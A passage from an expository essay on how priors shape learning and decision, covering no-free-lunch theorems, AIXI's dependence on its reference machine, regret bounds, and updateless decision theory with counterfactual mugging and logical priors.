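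So the theorem gives us a reason to act as if we had some prior, but it doesn't determine which one. It doesn't require us to keep the same prior either. Polson and Zantedeschi note that a forecaster can be admissible at every stage while using a different prior at each.

Admissibility does exclude some bad rules. Suppose someone uses the share of heads so far as the probability that the next coin toss lands heads. After three tails in a row, he gives heads a probability of zero. Under the logarithmic penalty we used for the universal prior, his loss is infinite if the next toss lands heads. This could happen with any coin that can land on either side, so his expected loss is infinite for every such coin. If he added half a head and half a tail to his count, he would give heads a probability of 12.5%, and his expected loss would always be finite. Polson and Zantedeschi use this example to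 show that the uncorrected rule is inadmissible.

The corrected forecast is Carnap's rule for two outcomes with λ = 1. Setting λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule, which puts the probability of heads at 20%. Every positive λ beats the uncorrected rule, λ = 0, but no positive λ beats another for every possible coin. Admissibility therefore rules out λ = 0 but doesn't determine which positive λ to use.

In other settings, no predictor is admissible. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) judges predictors by their long-run loss per observation. If a predictor does badly on data from some source, we can average its probabilities for whole sequences with the true probabilities for that source. The new predictor does perfectly on that source. On any other source, its total loss is at most one bit more than the original predictor's, which makes no difference to the long-run average.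 So no predictor is admissible unless some predictor does perfectly on every source under consideration.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert's "no-free-lunch" theorems of the 1990s seem to show that no way of learning from data is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a man who eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories, and 128 methods of predicting each day's result from the days before. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three and three mistakes in one.

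If we average over the eight histories, each method is wrong half the time. A method that expects tasty oatmeal after two tasty bowls does no better than one that expects the opposite. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Statisticians often choose between models by checking how well each predicts data they held back. By Wolpert's reasoning, they would be just as justified in choosing the model that predicts the held-back data worst.

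*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that, by design, the theorems exclude how well an algorithm reproduces examples it has already seen. A learner that has memorised six bowls is scored only on its predictions about new ones.

The dispute is about whether the average is itself a prior. The count of histories is a fact about a list, not a prior. But to conclude that the man should expect to be wrong half the time, we have to give each history a probability of 1/8. Under this prior, he can learn nothing about the third bowl from two tasty ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find the assumption unmotivated and say we can see it as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that someone who made it would think the sky as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, even after a thousand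 years of blue skies.

This is the same prior that prevented a reasoner from learning anything from a million digits of pi. Someone who applied it to morality would treat every way of labelling acts right or wrong as equally likely, so even if she knew for certain how to label 99 acts, she would learn nothing about the hundredth.

Averaging over all possible priors would still require us to choose how to weight them, as with the measures for the cube factory.

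The theorems do establish the weaker claim that a method whose only input is data must favour some histories over others to do better than chance. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) finds this bias in both main schools of statistics. Bayesians introduce it through a prior, and frequentists through their choice of hypotheses to test. Neither school's theory specifies which bias to use. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive* (2023) argues that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning when the data are simple. As with the universal prior, we would need some other reason to expect simple data.

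Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond by separating a learning method from the list of hypotheses we give it. Suppose the man considers two rules, "hot oatmeal is tasty" and "bright oatmeal is tasty". He tries a large random sample of bowls and adopts the rule that made fewer mistakes. He will almost certainly choose the better rule, or one nearly as good. He would have no such guarantee if he adopted the rule that made more mistakes. So we can justify his method relative to his list. But the guarantee holds even if both rules are bad, or if he should have considered the smell instead.

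### AIXI and the fear of trying anything else

So far, the person's choices haven't affected what she can learn. When they do, a bad prior can lead her to choices that keep her from seeing the evidence against it. The clearest example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It starts from a universal prior over the ways its surroundings could respond, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less.

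AIXI is optimal by definition, because no other way of acting has a higher expected reward under its prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter show that this guarantees little, because for any computable policy (a rule that specifies an action for every situation), they can design a prior that makes AIXI follow it.

The prior gives most of its weight to a world that behaves exactly as an ordinary universal prior would predict while AIXI follows the policy, but never rewards AIXI again once it deviates. Suppose this hypothesis starts out a hundred times as probable as the ordinary prior. As long as AIXI obeys, both make the same predictions, so no observation can change the odds. AIXI therefore continues to assign about a 99% chance to losing all future reward if it deviates. Even if deviating would otherwise lead to the best possible future, its expected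 value would be below 0.01. AIXI will therefore keep following the policy, whatever it is, as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so.

Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy it follows gets one bit in three right. Guessing by coin toss would do better, but AIXI never tries it, because an average reward of one third is much better than a 1% chance of something good.

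This prior corresponds to a choice of reference machine, which need not be very strange. By Leike and Hutter's formula, the machine in this example can run any program written for the ordinary machine if we add seven bits to it. Using such a machine could add only about seven bits to a predictor's total loss, however long the sequence, but it can deprive an agent that acts of almost all the reward it could have earned. The invariance theorem limits errors about what the agent observes. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but it never observes what would have happened if it had acted differently.

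There are exceptions. If AIXI maximizes only its next reward, no threat about the future can affect its choices. AIXI also learns to act well in certain environments where no mistake is permanent, provided it plans further and further ahead over time.

Another prior makes every policy optimal if AIXI counts only the rewards from its first thousand steps. Leike and Hutter define this prior using a machine that reads a thousand random bits and uses them to scramble AIXI's first thousand actions before its surroundings respond. AIXI's choice of actions then makes no difference to the rewards it expects.

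Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, or admissible, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property if we include all computable environments. So although Pareto optimality looks more objective because its definition doesn't mention a prior, it doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies.

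Suppose one agent always presses the left button and a rival presses the right button on the tenth step. Some computable environment treats the two alike for nine steps, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent presses left on the tenth step and 0 forever if it presses right. The rival does worse there, so it can't be at least as good as the first agent in every environment. We can construct such an environment for any policy, however foolish, against any rival that would earn a different total.

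Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward under a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the same universal Turing machine defines both its prior and the test's, but with different machines its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. For some choices of the test's machine, an agent that does nothing scores very close to the highest possible.

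### Judging a prior by its own probabilities

A person who calculates how well she expects to do by acting on her prior will usually conclude that she couldn't choose a better one. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) derives this from the decisions that people expect to face.

Suppose someone offers a woman a ticket that pays $1 if a conjecture is true and nothing otherwise. The price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1, and she buys the ticket if the price in dollars is below her credence in the conjecture. If her credence is x, her average loss compared with someone who knows the answer is (1 − x)²/2 dollars if the conjecture is true and x²/2 dollars if it is false. Both amounts are half her Brier score, which is the squared error of her credence, so the Brier score measures the practical cost of being wrong in this situation.

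Every coherent person expects her own credences to get the lowest Brier score. So if the woman's credence is 70% and her brother's is 10%, each expects to lose less money by acting on their own credence than on the other's.

If they expected other prices, they would get other penalties. Levinstein uses a theorem by Schervish to show that these, too, never lead a coherent person to prefer credences other than her own. Not every natural measure of error has this property. Suppose someone will draw a ball at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. If we add up the absolute differences between credence and truth, a person who gives 1/3 to each colour gets a penalty of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn, while a person who gives zero to all three gets a penalty of 1. Levinstein thinks this measure is hard to reject by reflecting on accuracy alone, but the measure doesn't represent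 the losses of anyone who maximises expected value.

The calculation can't support one prior over another, because it assumes that the woman weighs the possible losses by her own credences, and her brother disputes that assumption. AIXI would also endorse the prior that keeps it predicting one bit in three, since any other would lead to disaster when judged by that prior.

People sometimes expect other credences to be better than their own. If the woman's friend has checked a proof of the conjecture, she can expect his credence to be more accurate than hers without knowing what it is. Once he tells her, she can update on it. The standard test doesn't cover this case, because it compares her only with rivals whose credences she can write down. *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* (2023) notes that the test is also usually limited to rivals with credences in the same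 propositions, and considers a stronger test that would include more rivals.

Failing such a test can still be a reason for doubt. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) argues that it counts against a decision theory if the theory doesn't include itself among the acceptable ones, and that many alternatives to maximising expected value fail in this way. But a rule can pass such a test and still be bad. After one head in four tosses, the man who forecasts coin tosses from the share of heads so far would give the next toss a 25% chance of heads. He therefore expects the share to rise to 40% with probability 25% and fall to 20% with probability 75%, so his next forecast will average 25%. He sees no reason to revise his current forecast in either direction, even though his rule is inadmissible.

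### The limits of consistency

Most arguments for Bayesian norms, including the betting arguments, are about consistency. Consistency is a good goal, since someone who thinks long enough about a question should hope to end up with beliefs that don't conflict.

But we often can't work out how to repair a conflict from consistency alone. The person who gave 60% to both "91 is prime" and "7 × 13 is 91" could become coherent by lowering either figure to 40%. She has to do the multiplication to find out which to lower.

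The more serious problem is that a prior which captures nothing about the world is just a set of mistaken beliefs, and an agent can reason consistently from them without ever correcting them. AIXI with the bad prior is perfectly consistent. It has coherent probabilities, updates correctly on everything it sees and always maximises expected reward. It is still a failure by any ordinary standard, because it could do better and will never discover that it could.

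Reasonable priors usually seem to converge in practice, so consistent people who have them learn, provided they see plenty of evidence and can recover from their mistakes. But this makes consistency a good standard only for people who already have a reasonable prior. It is also a much weaker defense of consistency for updateless agents, which keep following the policy that looked best under their prior even after the evidence comes in.

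### Guarantees that don't rely on one prior

A guarantee of low regret doesn't depend on trusting a prior. Regret is the difference between what someone earned and what she would have earned by following the best of a fixed list of options throughout. Some rules keep regret low on every possible sequence of events, however improbable.

The programmer could use such a rule by choosing among her three programs at random, with a higher chance for those that would have earned more on past jobs. By a standard result, this can limit her expected regret over 10,000 jobs to about $7,400, or 74 cents a job. If 40% of the conjectures are true, the hybrid averages $42, so she can expect to average at least $41.26. She doesn't need to know the 40% in advance or assume that the conjectures resemble each other.

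A similar guarantee holds for coin tosses. Over a million tosses, the rule that adds half a head and half a tail to the observed counts loses at most about 11 bits compared with the best fixed forecast chosen afterwards. Polson and Zantedeschi point out that the average regret per toss therefore goes to zero. But the total regret of Laplace's rule is at most about 20 bits, so its average also goes to zero, and both rules meet the long-run standard.

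These guarantees replace the prior with other assumptions. We still have to choose the list of options. If the list contains only fixed forecasts and a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the best option is 50%, and a forecaster can have almost no regret while missing the pattern. The programmer also has to find out how each conjecture turned out, so that she knows what the other programs would have earned, and her choices mustn't affect which conjectures come up later.

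Without that last condition, low regret can be a poor goal. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp, which explores more than AIXI does. In any computable environment, and with any reference machine, the average gap between BayesExp's expected future reward and the best it could still achieve goes to zero. Leike and Hutter warn that an agent can meet this standard by falling into a trap where it can never earn a reward again, because every action is then equally good and the gap is zero. BayesExp also has to explore by taking actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A more cautious agent would need its prior to give it some idea of where the traps are before it had seen one.

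The feedback is also missing for moral theories. The man who chose the tofu curry knows what he paid for it and how it tasted, but he never learns whether the suffering of fish matters. He therefore can't calculate his regret, and no rule can use it to adjust his next choice.

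## Deciding from a prior that ignores what you have calculated

People who update on evidence can often recover from a bad prior. This is harder for someone who uses updateless decision theory (UDT), the rule of following the policy that looked best under your prior, even after you learn which possibility is actual. Her prior affects every decision she makes, however much evidence she has seen. If she also applies the rule to mathematics, she has to keep giving weight to results that her calculations have ruled out.

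### Paying after a lost toss

The standard example is the counterfactual mugging thought experiment, which Vladimir Nesov describes in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). Omega, a being who always tells the truth and predicts people's choices almost perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks a woman for $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that she would have paid after tails. She knows all this, and the coin has landed tails.

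If she updates on the toss, heads has a probability of zero and paying just costs her $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. She would gladly have signed a contract in advance that forced her to pay. Without the contract she refuses, and because Omega can predict this, she would have received nothing after heads either.

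Under UDT, she pays without a contract, and the odds don't have to be even. If her prior probability for heads is p, the policy of paying has an expected value of 10,000p − 100(1 − p) dollars, which is positive whenever p is above 1/101, or just under 1%.

The computer engineer Wei Dai invented UDT. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal version of it. A policy f specifies an action for every observation the agent might make, and its value is

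EU(f) = sum, over all outcomes E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

where U(E) is how good the outcome is and M(f, E) is the probability of that outcome if the agent follows f. The agent finds the best policy before taking any observation into account, and then does whatever the policy specifies for the observation it receives.

Dai's original version chose an action for one observation at a time. Suppose one copy of an agent receives the number 1 and another receives 2, and they win a prize only if they name different letters. An agent that considers each number separately may have no reason to prefer A or B in either case, so both copies could say A. An agent that chooses a whole policy can assign A to 1 and B to 2.

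UDT doesn't require people to ignore evidence. As *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out, an updateless agent can act on later information whenever its prior favours doing so. If someone offers the woman an ordinary bet after she has seen the coin, her best policy is to bet on the side she saw.

The argument also works without a being like Omega. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. If she has a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if Bob knows that she would show a low card, he can infer that a hidden card is high, which costs her $1. She then loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% and she loses only 25 cents each time, but this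 requires her to hide a low card even when showing it would save her money.

Paying Omega is best in expectation given the prior she held before the toss, but not given what she believes after tails. A defender of updating can say that her later beliefs should count because they include more evidence. UDT's supporters reply that a good decision rule shouldn't leave people wishing they had committed in advance to act differently. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results on when agents using various versions of UDT would keep their own decision rule. Even if an agent never wants to change its rule, that doesn't show its prior was good.

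### Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

Nesov also considers a version without a coin. Omega calculates the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8, and asks for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over $100 after an even digit.

The woman's choice now depends on how much arithmetic we build into her prior. If the prior gives odd and even equal probability, paying is worth $4,950, as before. If it includes the result of the calculation, odd has a probability of zero and paying is worth −$100. A prior can also fall in between. Suppose a quick test makes her 99% sure that the digit is even. If we include the test in her prior, paying is still worth $1 on average. If the test makes her 99.5% sure, paying loses about $50 on average.

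With the coin, it was fairly natural to use her probabilities from just before the toss. Pi has no such moment, since the digit was always 8. We could use the probabilities she had before she calculated the digit, before she learned how to calculate it, or before she had heard of pi. A prior that satisfied Strict Probabilism would include all of arithmetic from the start, so she would refuse, but nobody can have such a prior.

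### Slepnev's argument

Dai gave a more dramatic version of the problem in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), in which an artificial agent wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. Omega tells it that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that Omega has therefore given it control of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, a rival that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The agent checks the digit and finds that Omega is right.

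The rival now asks for control. Before they knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap universes, because each would have traded a 50% chance of 10^10 of its favourite objects for a 50% chance of 10^20. If the rival is right, it is hard to say how much of what it has calculated the agent should ignore. Dai asks what deal the agent would have made if it hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2. If the rival is wrong, perhaps the agent should have refused to swap even before it knew the digit, which also seems strange.

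One commenter replied that both agents can calculate the digit, so they should use that knowledge, and the paperclip agent should keep everything. Dai then asked what the agent should do if Omega offered, before the agent could calculate the digit, to replace it with one that would honour the deal. Accepting seems right. The commenter concluded that he no longer knew how to make such decisions. Learning the digit appears to make things worse for both agents, whatever the digit is.

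A week later, Vladimir Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) turned this into an argument about counterfactual mugging. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will face Omega. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to, and the AI gets whatever the program wins or loses. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that bets on unknown digits as it would on coin flips will write a program that pays.

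The program then pays even if the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. An AI that acts as it would have programmed its successor to act must also pay after doing the calculation. Slepnev therefore suggests that UDT may need a logical prior that never changes. This prior would encode its creator's arbitrary "logical degrees of caring" about what happens if various mathematical claims are true. He finds this conclusion startling and describes his post as speculative and probably confused.

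The argument shows that an agent with a 50–50 prior would want its successor to pay, but it doesn't justify the 50–50 prior. An AI that already knew the digit was even would write a program that refuses to pay, and it would be just as consistent. A commenter on the post asks whether it is always better to do what you would have committed to doing, and another says no, since the universe might punish people for that habit.

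### What would she have done if the digit were different?

If the 10,000th digit had been odd, Omega would have had to work out what the woman would do on finding that it was even. But her check would have shown that it was odd. A commenter on Slepnev's post objects that there is therefore no definite answer to what she would do after verifying something false. With a coin, we can at least describe a world in which it landed the other way.

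Nesov had proposed an answer in 2009 that treats her reasoning as a computer program with a procedure that calculates whether the digit is odd. Omega replaces the output of that procedure with "even" and runs the rest of the program. If the altered program pays, she gets the $10,000.

This works well if the digit enters her reasoning in only one place. It is harder to see how Omega could make the same change for the claim that 1 is even, because so much of her other knowledge depends on 1 being odd. One commenter argues that there is no objective answer in such cases, or even for a digit of pi, because the result depends on how Omega makes the change. A person who knew exactly how Omega worked could rewrite her own reasoning to get the money, but a different Omega might require a different rewrite.

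Another reply is to compare proof lengths. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, she pays" and "if the digit is even, she refuses" are both provable, because a false statement implies everything. Omega could rely on whichever has the shorter proof. If her program plainly pays everyone who asks, the first statement has a short proof. Proving the second would require showing that the digit is odd, which takes a long calculation.

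But some digits might have very short proofs, and it would then be unclear why she should lose $10,000 because a fact about pi was easier to prove than a fact about her. A defender can say that a digit only works as a coin if it is harder to work out than her behaviour. That seems reasonable, but proof lengths depend on the axioms. If we add the value of the digit as an axiom, its proof takes one line. The method therefore has a problem similar to the universal prior's dependence on a reference machine.

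In *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016), Demski recalls an argument from Garrabrant that avoids some of these difficulties. The woman can't rule out that she is part of Omega's simulation and that Omega has tampered with her check of the digit. If she is simulated, paying costs nothing and earns the real woman $10,000, and if she is real, it costs her $100. She should therefore follow the policy she would have endorsed in advance. This argument lets her pay without caring about worlds where arithmetic is different, because she is uncertain about an ordinary fact, whether someone is simulating her. But it depends on how Omega makes its predictions, and Demski leaves open how much this matters.

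The problem also arises for an agent's own choices. A fully specified program has to consider what would follow if it did something it provably doesn't do in order to evaluate a policy it won't adopt. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) concludes that a satisfactory version of UDT needs a better understanding of such "logical counterfactuals", and that it is not clear whether there is a satisfactory way to reason about them.

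### Caring about statements

Another commenter on Slepnev's post thinks a prior over mathematical statements is defined over the wrong kind of thing, because statements describe mathematical structures, just as sentences about planets describe planets. An agent might care about some structures more than others, but it would be a mistake to care about the statements themselves.

This would make paying after an even digit hard to justify. The axioms of arithmetic prove that the 10,000th digit is 8, so it is 8 in every structure that satisfies them. A prior over those structures gives no weight to an odd digit. To pay, she would have to care about something that no such structure contains.

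A commenter in the same discussion distinguishes between finding out where you are and finding out what there is. In the usual form of UDT, the agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds. When it sees tails, it learns only which kind of world it is in. The heads worlds remain in the collection, and the agent still cares about them. An agent that calculates a digit of pi learns that some worlds in the collection were never possible. The commenter thinks this breaks UDT's assumptions, and tentatively favours refusing.

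Someone else describes a safe that contains an ordinary fact and opens when you solve a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe seems the same as not knowing the solution, so perhaps you should treat the two kinds of ignorance alike. This is a good argument for using probabilities in both cases before you solve the problem, but it doesn't show that you should keep using them afterwards.

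### Three attempts at a workshop

In 2013 Slepnev and Paul Christiano, then a student at Berkeley, worked on logical priors at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They wanted an agent that would pay Omega without using the digit, but would still calculate the digit if someone offered an ordinary bet on it. Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes three attempts.

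The first approach built theories by adding axioms at random, as in Demski's earlier prior, but checked only for short proofs of a contradiction. This would allow theories whose contradictions nobody had yet found. But sometimes a theory leads to a short contradiction whether we add a sentence or its negation, and then the process can't continue.

Next they gave each theory a score between 0 and 1, equal to its chance of passing a randomly chosen test of consistency. A statement's score was that of the highest-scoring theory containing it. They then defined A as implying B if "A and B" scored as highly as A alone. By this definition, the axioms of Peano arithmetic would imply both that those axioms are consistent and that they are inconsistent, because either claim can be added to the axioms without contradiction.

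The third attempt used randomly generated proofs, with shorter ones more likely and invalid ones discarded. To estimate what would happen if the agent paid, we look only at proofs that conclude "if the agent pays, it gets this much" and see how often each amount occurs. Suppose there are only two such proofs, a 20-symbol one in which the agent gets $10,000 and a 30-symbol one in which it gets nothing. If each extra symbol halves a proof's probability, $10,000 gets a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

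This method also works in a theory that contains a contradiction. We can therefore take one theory in which the digit is even and another in which it is odd, give each a weight of 1/2, and average the results. The agent then pays Omega. However, it would also accept an ordinary bet that wins $300 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, because the bet is worth $100 on average. The agent would do better to calculate the digit first and accept only if it is odd, which is worth $150 on average.

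To fix this, the agent chooses which program to run next instead of choosing an action directly. For the ordinary bet, the best program calculates the digit and uses it. For Omega's offer, a program that always pays is worth $4,950, while one that calculates the digit and refuses if it is even is worth nothing. Slepnev called this approach UDT1.5 because he thought it might turn out to be wrong.

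Slepnev says that the algorithm gives the desired answers "given a suitable prior", but we still need a source for the weights on the two theories. If we gave the theory with an odd digit a weight below 1/101, the same algorithm would not pay.

### Thin logical priors

Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* describes the difficulty as a change in what an agent cares about. Before the agent calculates the digit, it is willing to give up money if the digit is even in order to gain money if it is odd. Once it has calculated that the digit is even, it no longer cares about the odd case. Its earlier self therefore has a reason to stop its later self from acting on the calculation.

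He doubts that we can neatly separate an agent's probabilities from its values here. The mugging shows why. If a dollar in the odd case matters k times as much to the woman as a dollar in the even case, she should adopt the paying policy when

(p / (1 − p)) × k > 1/100

where p is now her prior probability that the digit is odd. As with the two curries, her choice depends only on the product of the odds and the scale. A logical prior could therefore represent her probabilities, her values or some mixture of both, and her choices wouldn't tell us which.

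Benson-Tilsen asks for what he calls a thin logical prior. A computer should be able to calculate it, and calculating it more precisely shouldn't add any new mathematical facts. It should also contain enough information about the consequences of different policies for the agent to choose between them, and allow the agent to benefit from later calculations. He sums up the puzzle as "how can you meta-think without doing any actual thinking?" These aims are hard to satisfy together because working out the consequences of a policy usually takes some mathematics.

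Logical induction doesn't meet these conditions, because the traders keep doing mathematics and their trades move the prices. Once they have worked out a digit of pi, we have no good way to ask what the prices would have been if the calculation had turned out differently. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* reports a related mistake, in which the agent ignores what it has learned about which mathematical theory it is in, but not the results of its calculations.

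A simpler option is a "small" prior, which an agent works out once and then uses to decide what to calculate next. The agent might be stable, but all we could say about its behaviour is that it does whatever seemed best at that one moment. A thin prior is supposed to let us say more about how the agent will behave.

Benson-Tilsen allows a thin prior to include some mathematics from the start. If the prior includes the fact that the 10,000th digit is even, the agent won't pay Omega over that digit and won't later regret refusing. Only facts the agent learns afterwards cause a conflict with its earlier self, so we can't use stability to decide which facts to include. He also suggests that a good thin prior may depend partly on human judgment, in which case we couldn't identify it by mathematics alone.

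### Treating your own proofs as news

In a report announced in MIRI's *New report* (2014), Christiano found a different problem with building mathematical knowledge into a prior, which he called the paradox of ignorance. *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* explains it with two agents who want to know whether every number passes some test. The weaker agent has to ask whether each number passes, and treats each answer as evidence. The stronger agent may be able to calculate the answers itself.

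Suppose both agents start with a credence of 10% that every number passes, and think that if this is false, each number has a 50% chance of passing. The weaker agent hears that the first ten numbers pass. This is 1,024 times as likely if the general claim is true, so the agent's credence rises to about 99%. If the stronger agent's prior already includes the first ten results, it gives them a probability of 1 whether or not the general claim is true. Hearing about them leaves the stronger agent's credence at 10%, so it seems to do worse because it can calculate more.

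In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski traces the paradox to a difference in how an agent treats outside proofs and its own. The agent treats a result from someone else's computer as evidence, whereas its own calculation just changes its probabilities. Demski looks for a prior that treats both the same way. When the agent learns from any source that a sentence S is provable, it should conditionalize on "S is provable" and become certain of S.

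His construction draws sentences at random, like his earlier prior, but checks their consistency using only the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and some general principles about provability. A computer can always complete this check, so the new prior is computable. It can also give positive probability to "2 + 2 = 5" until someone proves otherwise.

One of the principles is that whatever is provable is true. Without it, the process could keep both "S is provable" and "not S", so learning that S is provable would not make the agent certain of S. Demski prefers conditioning on "S is provable" to conditioning directly on S, because an updateless agent wouldn't automatically trust whatever its future self claimed to have proved.

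The proof works for any way of drawing the sentences that gives each one a positive probability, so it covers a large family of priors. Some would give an odd digit a probability of 50% and others less than 1/101, so agents with different priors from this family could disagree about whether to pay Omega. Demski also hadn't shown that the probabilities converge as the agent proves more theorems, and his prior doesn't yet treat a long, unsuccessful search for a proof as evidence against a claim.

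### Handing control to a better calculator

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), by Garrabrant, explains why coin tosses are much easier to handle than calculations. In the usual models of UDT, the agent knows all of mathematics from the beginning and learns only from observation. It can therefore choose a complete policy at the start, which its later selves can follow without thinking. If it will see 20 coin tosses, it needs a table with about a million rows, each of which it understands.

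An agent that is still learning mathematics can't write such a table, because its later selves will find proofs it hasn't thought of and ask questions it can't yet state. It has to choose a program that will do a lot of reasoning on its behalf, rather than a policy. Garrabrant compares this to a person who designs a machine more capable than herself and wants it to keep serving her purposes. The agent's guide has to be simple enough for its early self to follow, and its later self has to keep using its greater abilities to serve that guide. More generally, Demski and Garrabrant say that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation.

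Dai has become less confident. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he writes that it is not clear how to make the most obvious version of logical updatelessness work, and that he isn't sure whether UDT is on the right track.

### Kosoy's division

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, thinks we should rely on a prior about physics but learn about logic. On the most natural reading, someone who follows this advice pays Omega after the coin lands tails but refuses after calculating that the digit is even. They still need probabilities for calculations they haven't done, but they never have to pay for the sake of a possibility they have shown to be contradictory.

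Kosoy's formal version of the idea requires low regret. She believes that an agent that meets this requirement will eventually learn, though she had not proved it when she said this. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel develop a related theory in which each hypothesis covers both the physical world and the results of computations.

The division has a drawback. Before the woman can calculate the digit, she would still want to bind herself to pay, and Slepnev's AI would still write a successor that pays. She can get the benefit anyway if she binds herself in time, but she would have to choose her commitments while she knew very little mathematics, and some of them might be bad.

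It may also be hard to say what counts as logic. Suppose she reads the digit in a printed table, so that she learns the result of a calculation by observing ink on paper. She pays if she treats what she learned as physics, but refuses if she treats it as logic. The same difficulty arises in reverse with the safe that opens when someone solves a mathematical problem.

Even if we could draw the line, she would need a prior about physics. In the discussion of Dai's post, Kosoy says that this prior is subjective and that no prior does best in every universe. Kosoy expects there to be a right class of priors, whose members differ by at most a constant factor. Someone who updates on plentiful evidence can usually overcome such a factor, but in a single counterfactual mugging it can determine whether to pay. Paying is worth $4,950 with a prior of 1/2 for heads, and about −$50 with a prior of 1/200.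 Under UDT, seeing the coin land doesn't reduce the disagreement between two people with these priors.

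## Relying on a particular human prior

Since UDT depends heavily on the prior, we might choose the one humans actually hold. Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) argues for something close to this, but adds that we don't yet know what our prior is and should keep revising it as we find out.

### Lizard World

Examples of UDT usually assume that the agent's prior fits the problem. The woman facing Omega gives heads a 50% probability, believes what Omega says, and has no other reason to pay or refuse. Demski asks how she came to have such a convenient prior. More realistically, she started out knowing very little and had to learn that Omega exists and predicts people well. To learn this, she needed a broad prior, such as the universal prior, which would include many bizarre worlds.

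Demski's example is Lizard World. Suppose the woman's prior gives equal chances to her living on Earth and in a world run by lizards. The lizards value updating for its own sake, so they reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. Paying is worth $4,950 on Earth, as before. Averaged over both worlds, it is worth $2,475, while refusing is worth half of whatever the lizards offer. If they offer more than $4,950, she should refuse according to UDT.

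She may have spent her whole life on Earth without seeing any sign of these lizards, but that makes no difference under UDT. Someone who updated on her surroundings would ignore the lizards, although she would also refuse Omega.

A smaller probability for Lizard World raises the price but doesn't remove the problem. If the probability is q, the lizards have to offer more than

$4,950 × (1 − q) / q

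which is about $490,000 when q is 1% and about $5 billion when q is one in a million. If there is no limit on how good an outcome can be, a broad prior can include lizards who offer enough.

One commenter on Demski's post replies that other worlds might reward the opposite behaviour, so the effects could cancel. Demski admits he overstated the problem, but doesn't expect everything to cancel. He thinks such possibilities would still often influence an agent with a broad prior more than what it knows about its own world. To show that the effects cancel, we would need a reason to give the two kinds of world equal weight, which is hard to get from the principle of indifference.

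Wei Dai objects that people who update have the same problem. Someone's prior might give a high probability to a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples. She would then avoid apples all her life, whatever she saw. Demski answers that an updating agent has defences that UDT lacks. Evidence can count against many such hypotheses, a preference for simplicity can make others improbable from the start, and people can correct the agent's estimates of how good its options are. Dai seems to be right that everything depends on the prior when the god leaves no trace. But UDT is also vulnerable to hypotheses that the evidence has already refuted, such as Lizard World.

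### Learning with a delay

Demski's other example is a mugging that never ends. Omega returns every week, asks for another $100, and explains that it is still using the original coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week in which the woman would have paid after tails. The calculation is the same in the hundredth week as in the first, so under UDT she pays forever. (Demski assumes that later money counts for less, which keeps the totals finite.)

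He expects many readers to feel by then that they are wasting money on a world that never existed, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. But Dai is content to keep paying, and another commenter says this is just a single mugging paid in instalments.

To allow learning, Demski considers a condition he calls Eventual Learning. On day t, the agent follows UDT but uses a prior that includes everything it had observed by some earlier day, f(t). The delay can be long, but f(t) must grow without limit, so the prior eventually includes every observation.

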